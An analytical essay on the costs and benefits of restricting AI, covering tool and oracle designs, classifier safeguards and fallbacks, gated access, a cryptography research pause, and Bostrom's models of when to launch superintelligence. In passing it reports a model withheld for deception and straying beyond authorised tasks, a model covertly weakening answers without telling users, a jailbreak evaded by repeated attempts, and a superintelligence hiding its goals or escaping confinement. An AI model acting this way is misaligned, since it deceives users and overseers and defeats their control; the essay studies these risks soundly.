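It could also help them choose a test to find out which theory is right. A test on liver cells is more useful if the two theories predict different results, and the system can calculate how much more useful. People run the test, add the result to the data, and ask again. This cycle covers much of what scientists do, and it never requires the system to prefer one outcome to another. Bengio and colleagues think the rule favoring simpler theories also makes a hidden agenda unlikely, since even ten extra bits of instructions would divide a theory's starting weight by 1,024. They offer this as a reason for optimism and say the threat needs more research.

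The hospitals' system could no longer take actions such as ordering molecules or directing robots, though Bengio and colleagues suggest using a separate narrow agent to run laboratory equipment, with the Scientist AI checking each action. Misuse would remain possible, because a system that can answer questions about all of biology can also estimate which virus would spread fastest. A second copy of the system would have to screen questions and withhold dangerous answers, which would also block some useful ones. A user could still turn the system back into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened.

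Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has since worked on the theory. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous goals. LawZero concludes that "there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety". Even if that is true, accuracy is only part of what makes a system useful, and someone else still has to act on a perfectly accurate adviser's advice. No one has measured what a full-size version could do, either. LawZero has raised about $35 million, while a version on the scale of the leading models would cost billions, according to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026).

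In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, also proposes narrow systems, each superintelligent in a particular field and with real restrictions on its autonomy. Suleyman hopes these would deliver "almost all the benefits of AI". The main example is MAI-DxO, which Microsoft tested on diagnostic puzzles published in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. It solved 85% of them, while human doctors solved about 20% at best. The result is striking, but MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that coordinates other models, so a narrow product may still depend on general models.

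Suleyman's list of hoped-for benefits also includes a companion for everyone that helps people learn, act and get things done. Such a companion would probably have to work across many domains and need a fair amount of autonomy to get things done. Another difficulty, which Suleyman acknowledges, is that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely.

### Would people keep using tools?

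All of these designs depend on people being content with what the limited system offers. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about the idea in the early 2010s, used Google Maps as his example of a tool. It works out the best route and shows it to the driver, whereas an agent would work out the route and then drive it. If software calculates the best action as a separate step, programmers can omit the step that carries it out.

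The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement would not last, because users and developers would keep finding reasons to add autonomy.

One reason is speed. If people account for half the time a trading firm takes to make a decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the firm's speed, and a rival that decides without people will beat it. As the AI improves, people account for a larger share of the remaining time, so the firm gains more by removing them. People may even make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, human judgement helped at first, but from about 2007 teams increasingly lost through human errors, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

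The strength of this argument depends heavily on the task. Suppose each round of the cancer search takes 13 weeks in the laboratory and one week of human review. Removing the reviewers would save only 7% of the time, so a hospital might well decide to keep them. The trading firm would save half its time. This fits the simulation, where approvals reduced the skilled agent's performance by a factor of 4.9 in the digital setting and 1.9 in the physical one. Pressure to remove human checks should therefore be strongest in purely digital work, where Luuk thinks the natural limits on a dangerous system are weakest.

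Gwern's other reason is that a system learns more if it can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. A clinical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed size, and many other kinds of learning also need less data when the learner can adapt along the way. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent will do at least as well as a tool, because it can always choose to only answer questions, given enough data to learn when that is best.

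The proof doesn't show how much better the agent will be, and Gwern's idea of agency is broad enough to include a neural network choosing which part of a picture to examine. Bengio and colleagues would not count that as dangerous, and their own design chooses experiments by calculating what people would learn from them. So Gwern may be right that good tools need to make many choices, and Bengio may also be right that they need no goals concerning the outside world. It remains unresolved whether developers can train a system to make excellent choices without also giving it such goals. LawZero's approach is never to reward the predictor for the real-world effects of its answers.

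The forum post *Tools want to become agents* raises another difficulty, which no training method removes. If the hospitals ask a tool for the best plan to find a drug, an accurate answer might be to connect the tool to the laboratory and let it run the search, because the tool is the best resource they have. They could refuse, but they would lose the benefits of the better plan.

Events have supported Gwern's view of the demand for agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that laboratories are trying to make AIs into agents because users want agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours much the same thing, and now plans an agentic version of the Scientist AI. It would use the honest predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates.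 Bengio expects this version to keep the predictor's guarantees, but LawZero's published argument does not cover agents built on top of the predictor, so for now the agentic version is more useful but less secure.

### Results from specialised and general systems

Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a real counterpart to the hospitals' search. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* describes how one specialised system, PandaOmics, picked out a protein called TNIK as the target, and another, Chemistry42, generated a molecule to block it. Neither task required the ability to persuade people or break into computer systems.

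The earlier, smaller trial measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. AJMC reports that over 12 weeks this rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in those on a placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). The intervals overlap and some patients stopped treatment because of liver damage or diarrhoea, so the investigators asked for larger and longer trials.

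Insilico Medicine (2026), the company behind the drug, announced the start of the final stage, Phase 3, in July. About 320 patients will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. A superintelligence could not shorten those 52 weeks, though it might have chosen a better molecule to test. Rentosertib shows that narrow systems can get a new drug as far as Phase 3. It doesn't yet show that the drug works well enough to approve, or that narrow systems could find the drugs researchers most want.

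Breast cancer screening offers firmer evidence for a smaller benefit. Gommers and colleagues (2026, *The Lancet*) reported the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by radiologists using an AI system or by two radiologists without one. The radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. The AI only reads breast images, and a radiologist remains responsible for the decision.

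The most impressive result of the year came from the opposite kind of system. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations for the flow of fluids can "blow up". Quanta Magazine reports that about 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and that the proof has been verified in the programming language Lean. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the developer Simon Willison, the agents took about 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages, and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

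Having a person approve every step would have been impractical. At one minute per message, the job would take 45,000 hours, or more than 22 years of full-time work. OpenAI also set the same unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, rather than building a system for fluid equations. Either narrow scope or close supervision might have prevented this result, although both limits sacrificed little of the benefit in breast screening.

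OpenAI's proof is weaker evidence for autonomy than it first appears. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI began after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and mathematicians have argued about the credit since. If other people's ideas contributed to the proof, the agents did less of the discovery themselves. The effort also cost millions of dollars, so part of the achievement is due to the amount of computation. A more specialised system with the same budget might have done well too, but nobody has run that comparison.

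### Which benefits need generality or autonomy?

Reading mammograms, predicting the shapes of proteins and proposing molecules seem to need neither broad scope nor broad access. People can define each task in advance and check the answers against known results, and a system trained only for one of these tasks can still exceed human ability at it. Limits on scope and access would take away very little of the benefit here.

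Choosing which protein to attack in pancreatic cancer is different, because the clue could come from any part of biology, or from chemistry or statistics. The task requires broad knowledge, but not obviously autonomy. A Scientist AI, if it worked, could supply the theory and suggest the experiment, and human review would add some weeks to a process that already takes years. The delay would be greater if the hospitals could afford to run thousands of experiments at once, because people would then be the slowest part of the process. A narrow agent running the laboratory equipment could recover much of that time.

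Mathematics appears to need a great deal of autonomy, but only inside the computer. The Navier–Stokes agents had to try, share and abandon ideas without asking anyone, but in principle they could have done this on an isolated network and sent out only a finished proof. So a strict limit on access would keep most of the benefit, while a limit on autonomous reasoning would destroy it. The same may be true of designing software or searching it for flaws, although a list of flaws is dangerous as soon as it leaves the network.

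The losses are greatest where people need the system to act, because a system that only gives advice then keeps little of the value. Gwern points out that people want to be at their destination, not to get good advice about the route. A personal assistant is much less useful if it can't book anything, and a system that defends a hospital's network against a fast automated attack can't wait for someone to approve each response. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that a safe superintelligent agent may be necessary to defend people against a rogue one. A narrow agent can keep more of the value in a narrow job such as driving a car, but running a company or defending a country isn't a narrow job.

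## What do restrictions on today's models cost their users?

Nobody has built a Scientist AI or a low-bandwidth oracle at full scale, so nobody has measured what users would lose with either. But companies already restrict the general-purpose models they sell, and some of the drawbacks are documented. Most of these restrictions are safeguards, meaning refusals, filters and access rules placed around a model that still has the restricted ability. Developers can also try to keep the ability out of the model by filtering its training data or making it unlearn something after training. Safeguards seem to hinder most users little, but they can hinder biologists and security researchers a lot.

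### How a safeguard works

Suppose a biologist at a hospital asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, how a modified virus could carry a gene into a pancreatic tumour.

1. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check the request. Anthropic runs them on every request to Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2.
2. If no classifier fires, Fable 5 answers.
3. If the biology classifier fires, the request goes to a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus line, and the biologist can see the switch. Anthropic calls this a fallback.
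4. A few kinds of request, such as attempts to extract Fable's reasoning, get no answer from either model.

A classifier can also flag a harmful answer rather than a suspicious question. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company chose Opus 5 as the replacement in biology because the model is capable but knows less biology than Fable 5, so it can't help a malicious user as much.

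The Opus models have lighter restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may fall back to the older Opus 4.8 when someone asks for an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break into a system. Biology questions don't trigger this switch, because Anthropic judges the two models weaker than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to significant risk. Anthropic therefore withholds more of a model's dangerous abilities the stronger they are, so Fable's customers get a weaker model's answer in some of the fields where Fable is furthest ahead.

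### Who loses useful answers?

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards redirected even basic questions about cancer to a weaker model, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic said it had set the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless content. In its early data, more than 95% of sessions had no requests redirected to the weaker model.

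That average could hide a heavy burden on a few people. If 200 out of 10,000 sessions are about biology and 150 of those fall back to the weaker model, the overall fallback rate is only 1.5%, but the rate for biology sessions is 75%.

The 95% figure also doesn't show what share of fallbacks were mistakes. That share could be very high, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million biology requests come from people planning harm, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. The classifier would stop 99 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones.

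Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. A cut that large, two months after launch, suggests that most of the original blocks protected nobody. Virology and toxicology stayed restricted, and hospitals would need both. Drug developers must test whether a molecule poisons healthy organs, and some experimental cancer treatments use modified viruses. Anthropic accepts that legitimate users will lose some answers, reasoning that misuse of biology could be catastrophic.

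How much a user loses from a fallback depends on the gap between the two models on the task. If the biologist asks a basic question about cancer, the loss is almost nothing, because Opus can answer it too. The loss is much greater if the biologist needs help with a long, original project that only Fable 5 could finish.

Security researchers face a similar problem because they use the same techniques as attackers. In an earlier version of its help page, Anthropic told them to expect high fallback rates from Fable, though Fable would help with routine tasks. The rules for Opus 5 are narrower but still affect ordinary defensive work. Opus 5 will search a program's source code for flaws, but a request to search the finished program without the source may fall back. A software company has the source code for its own product, but a researcher checking whether a hospital's infusion pump is safe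 from hackers often doesn't, because the manufacturer keeps it private. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report how they did it, may also get the weaker model.

Fortune (2026) reported that under Anthropic's first restriction on AI development, Fable 5 would still answer requests in this area, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness and without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The harm extends beyond those requests, because an AI researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the question was hard or the answer was deliberately weakened, and so has reason to doubt good answers as well. Critics objected that a tool should either do the job or tell the user that it won't. Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 now lists AI development among the subjects that can trigger a fallback or a block.

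A classifier leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't worsen the answers to requests it lets through. Safety training does change the model, and researchers call any resulting loss of ability a safety tax. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) found that reasoning models became worse at reasoning after being trained to refuse harmful requests. But the tax isn't always large. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an average exam score of 73.7% before the model's training on human feedback and 74.0% after it. These results come from older models, and the tax on the leading models of late 2026 could be higher or lower.

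### Gated access

Under gated access, a developer gives vetted users the full model and everyone else a restricted version. OpenAI took this approach in September 2026, when it announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Trusted testers would get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

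Vetting helps with the problem that Mattsson and colleagues proved for public advice, because the developer no longer has to tell attackers everything it tells defenders. Gated access might remove nearly all the difficulties the safeguards cause for a large hospital with a security department.

But a developer has to judge people by evidence it can check, such as an employer, a publication record or a government's recommendation. A graduate student, a self-employed security researcher or a clinic with one part-time technician may have none of these. Criminals can attack the clinic as easily as they attack a large hospital. The clinic benefits if trusted testers find a flaw in widely used software and the manufacturer fixes it, but no trusted tester is likely to look for flaws in the clinic's own network.

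### What do the restrictions prevent?

The harm a safeguard prevents depends on four factors, only some of which can be measured: how many people would try to misuse the model, how much the model would improve their chances, how bad the result would be, and how many of those people the safeguard stops.

The best evidence on how much AI models help people with biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, or about four people against five. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but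 that difference could also be due to chance.

Taken at face value, the trial suggests that biology safeguards on those models prevented very little, at least from beginners, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models might have reduced a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

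There are good reasons not to apply the result to Fable 5. The models in the trial were about a year older, and Anthropic restricts Fable 5 because of its skill at long, original research, which the trial didn't test. Trained virologists already have the manual skills that novices lack, and might gain far more from a model that can plan a project or explain why an experiment failed. Only a new trial with current models and more experienced people could settle how much the present restrictions prevent.

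There is some evidence on how many misusers a safeguard stops. The US government imposed export controls after someone found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 returned on 1 July, Fable had a new classifier that blocked this technique in more than 99% of cases. That is a good result against one known technique, but if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 40% chance of getting through at least once. To prevent this, the developer would need to notice the repeated attempts and close the account.

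### The cryptography pause of 2026

Encryption relies on mathematical operations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the most widely used systems, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but an eavesdropper would have to recover them from their product. A sufficiently large quantum computer could do that, so governments and companies have begun to replace RSA and similar systems with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematical problems. Finding a weakness in any of these systems helps attackers read secrets and helps defenders decide what to replace.

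Anthropic published two such discoveries in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing documents, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world was already choosing new algorithms and could test them before relying on them.

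The laboratories also kept some discoveries secret. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and protects its secrets. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

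The government asked the laboratories to pause cryptography research. The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused, with Anthropic in a "holding pattern" since October and Google at a standstill since November (Geo News, 2026, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*), but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had.

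The public learned of the secret discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In the notice, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA mentioned discoveries by AI companies that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A new system can't protect messages already recorded, so each month of delay exposes more secrets.

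Two days earlier, Anthropic had published separate work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much post-quantum cryptography, and many people confused the two. The lattice work includes an attack that would need a quantum computer of astronomical size. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the lack of detail about the secret findings led to speculation that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. The secrecy itself therefore did harm, because outsiders could not check how serious the weakness was.

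On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

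Three days later, the NSA said in a statement that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It said it was working with the laboratories to protect their models, research and staff from foreign intelligence services. The agency denied a general slowdown but didn't directly address whether it had asked for a pause in cryptography. Both accounts could be true if the NSA regards a pause in one field as a security measure rather than a slowdown in technology.

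The pause may also become more permanent. According to Geo News, the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, a first look at any significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do. These rules would be a strict form of gated access. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. AI companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign staff or restrict key research to Americans.

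Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, makes the main argument against slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports care in disclosing discoveries, because defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic system only after many experts have tried and failed to break it, so a pause in those attempts would leave everyone less sure which systems are safe. And no one can assume that mathematics will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

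The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts also expect controls to harm national security. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds and who sees the results.

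One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones by some estimates. If Chinese laboratories had worked on the same problems at full speed throughout, the pause would have cut that lead by about two thirds. But the 90-day figure is for AI models in general, and nobody outside China knows how far its laboratories have got with code-breaking.

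Goldwasser's argument is strongest for research that tests the new systems, because defenders are about to rely on them. It is weaker for research that turns a known weakness in an old system into a working attack. Defenders already know they should replace the old systems, so a working attack would help them little, but it would greatly help a spy who stole it. More work on the old systems could still show which ones to replace first. A pause on only working attacks would keep most of the defensive benefit, but researchers may not know in advance whether their work will produce one.

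### Withholding a whole model

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Screening users' requests with a classifier would have been a poor remedy, because the model could have deceived even an honest user with a harmless request.

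OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Customers therefore waited between two and six weeks longer than planned for a new flagship model, and they could use older or rival models in the meantime. They lost little because OpenAI had a replacement nearly ready. They would have lost much more if the company had not known how to fix the problem.

### Would a superintelligence be different?

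Some of what users lose today is due to crude classifiers, and developers could reduce those losses without giving up any safety, as Anthropic did when it cut biology blocks by 85%. If classifiers keep improving, a restricted superintelligence may block fewer harmless answers for biologists than Fable 5 did in its first two months.

The answers they did lose would matter more, however. Fallbacks are tolerable now because Opus 5 is also a very good model. If only a superintelligence could find the pancreatic drug, a fallback would leave the hospitals with the research they could have done without the superintelligence. Classification would also be harder, because a classifier now mostly has to recognise dangerous requests from people, but it might then have to judge answers from a system far more intelligent than itself.

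The cryptography case is closer to what a superintelligence might do, because the danger began with a discovery inside the laboratory, before any customer could ask for it. Safeguards on customers can't prevent such a discovery. The government still passed on much of the benefit by telling people to replace their old systems without telling them how to break those systems. This worked because the replacement standards already existed. If a superintelligence discovered how to make a new virus with no vaccine, people could do much less in response to a similar warning.

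## How much risk or delay would the benefits justify?

Delaying superintelligence could mean that people die of diseases it would have cured. By contrast, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers only had to use older models for a few weeks. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts these deaths against any decision to wait.

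Nobody knows how many of them a superintelligence could prevent. Bostrom expects it could lead to cures for all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Haggstrom reports in *Full speed ahead!* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has forecast that AI could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. If medicine advanced at the same pace, someone who fell ill at the end of that decade would get treatments that human researchers alone would have needed another ninety years to find.

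Medical benefits might lag behind advances in AI. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass long trials and then reach billions of people. Rentosertib's final trial alone treats each patient for a year. Treatments for ageing would be even harder to test, since the direct way to learn whether one adds thirty years to people's lives is to wait thirty years. A superintelligence might invent a faster test, but someone would have to confirm that the test predicts what happens to patients.

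### Launch now or never

Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, only later. He compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

Bostrom's first model offers one choice, between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. People live to about 73 on average and the median person is a little over 30, so the model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate a person would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises expected lifespan when

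(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

If superintelligence extended the 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would go back up to 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now.

These figures would fall only modestly if the treatments arrived slowly. If they took ten years to arrive after the launch, and people kept dying at the old rate until then, the 97% would fall to 96% and the 33% to 28%.

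The alternative to launching matters more. Using 40 years in the formula assumes that people who forgo superintelligence get nothing in its place, but they could still use limited AI, such as the specialised systems that found rentosertib. One commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls the choice between superintelligence and nothing a false dichotomy. If limited AI alone raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 50 years, at no risk, the highest acceptable risk for a superintelligence that offers 60 years would fall from 33% to 17%, since 1 − 50/60 is about 0.17. If limited AI could provide all 60 years, no risk would be worth taking. But if superintelligence offered 1,400 years, the extra ten would only lower the limit from 97% to 96%. Limited AI therefore does little to weaken the case for taking risks unless it can do a large part of what a superintelligence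 could do.

### How long to wait

Developers can also wait and use the time to make the system safer. In Bostrom's second model, each person has a 1-in-40 chance of dying in each year before the launch, and the risk that the launch kills everyone falls by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances.

Suppose the risk is 50% now and research removes a tenth of it each year. A person alive today has a 50% chance of surviving an immediate launch. If developers wait a year, the risk falls to 45%, and the person's chance of surviving both the year and the launch is 0.975 × 0.55, or 54%, so the wait is worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to 10%, another year would lower it by only one percentage point. The person's chance of surviving would fall from 90% to 0.975 × 0.91, or 89%, so it would be better to launch.

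The best time to launch lies between these two points, when

risk = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (0.0007), and *r* measures how fast research reduces the risk. If research removes a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), which is 0.105 when *g* is 10%. The formula then gives 18.6%. If the risk starts at *p*₀, it takes

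*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years to fall that far. If *t* comes out negative, the risk is already low enough and the model recommends launching at once.

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Launch when the risk is | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
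| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A commenter who programmed the model found the error.)

Both very slow and very fast safety research favour an early launch. If the risk is 50% and research removes 1% of it each year, waiting a year makes the launch safer by half a percentage point, but 2.5% of people die during that year. If research removes 90% of the risk each year, waiting is well worthwhile, but a year or two is enough. The longest waits are justified when research is fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but too slow to finish soon.

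Under the model, if safety makes no progress, the best choice is to launch immediately even at a 95% risk, because a 5% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 70 years of life, compared with 40 without launching. At a 99% risk, the best choice is never to launch. Haggstrom, who has been writing about the dangers of AI for a decade, finds recommendations like launching at a 95% risk reckless.

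The model also overstates the harm of waiting, because it assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year. That would be about 200 million of the world's 8 billion people, more than three times the 62 million who actually die. The average person has about 40 years left, but most of the deaths come towards the end of that time, when today's young people are old. If research removes 10% of the risk a year, using the actual death rate of about 0.8% lowers the risk at which launching is best in the model from 19% to 6%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the wait is then about 11 years instead of 8 months, or slightly under 11 years if one allows for the death rate rising as these people age.

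### Impatience and caution

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom accounts for this with a 3% discount rate, which makes each year count for about 3% less than the year before. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years are worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also lengthens the best delay. With a 50% risk and research that removes 1% of it a year, the best choice in the model is to wait 29 years instead of launching at once.

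Discounting instead favors an earlier launch if life afterward would be much better than life now, because impatient people want the better life sooner. But even an infinitely good future would not always justify an immediate launch, because waiting can give people who care only about reaching that future a better chance of getting there. With the same discount rate and research that removes 10% of the risk a year, waiting would still be better whenever the risk was above 34%.

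Most people are also cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom represents this by raising the total value of a person's years to the power 0.74, a figure based on studies in health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only 67% more valuable, so the coin flip is a bad bet. If the risk starts at 50%, research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and life after the launch is twice as good as now, this adjustment lengthens the optimal wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. The launch would still have a 21% chance of killing everyone, and many people would not consider that cautious.

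### Why a late pause often comes out best

In these models developers can launch whenever they like, and safety research always advances at the same rate. Bostrom's more elaborate model has two phases. Before anyone can build AGI (Bostrom uses this term and superintelligence loosely), safety researchers have to work on weaker systems. Once a full system exists, they can test it and use its abilities in their research, so progress should speed up for a while and then slow down as they use up the best ideas.

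In one version, research cuts the remaining risk by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. The first 1.3 years therefore cut the risk by 48%, while the next five cut what remains by only 23%. If the initial risk is 20% or 50%, the best pause before launch is exactly those 1.3 years. At 5% it is under four months, and at 80% it is 6.3 years.

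Under the model, it can also be best to speed up the work before the pause, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away, research until then removes 5% of the risk a year, and the risk is 50%. If developers could build the system at once, the best plan would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have.

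The advice follows from the assumption that safety research speeds up once the system exists, and Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate the idea rather than measuring them. Researchers will learn less from the finished system if it deceives them, and Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its goals or its intelligence. The model also assumes that all the danger comes at launch, although a system clever enough to escape confinement could do harm during testing. If either problem is serious, hurrying to build the system to study it could be a bad mistake.

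Another version of Bostrom's model adds safety tests. The developers don't know whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and they run a new test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15% to 17%, because developers can launch sooner when the results are good. Testing improves the expected outcome in every scenario, but only because the developers in the model always act on the results. Bostrom also lists many ways a real pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less careful developers.

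Better medicine would reduce the number of deaths during a pause. If doctors could cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% five years from now, without a superintelligence, a 50-year wait for safety research would involve fewer deaths than a ten-year wait at today's rates. Bostrom accepts that limited AI might produce such a breakthrough, and tests a case in which death rates drop as soon as AGI becomes possible. With a starting risk of 80%, the best pause then rises from 6.3 years to 18. One commenter complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, despite modelling safety research in great detail. The complaint is fair, since a supporter of limited AI would hope for exactly this kind of breakthrough.

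### One launch for everyone

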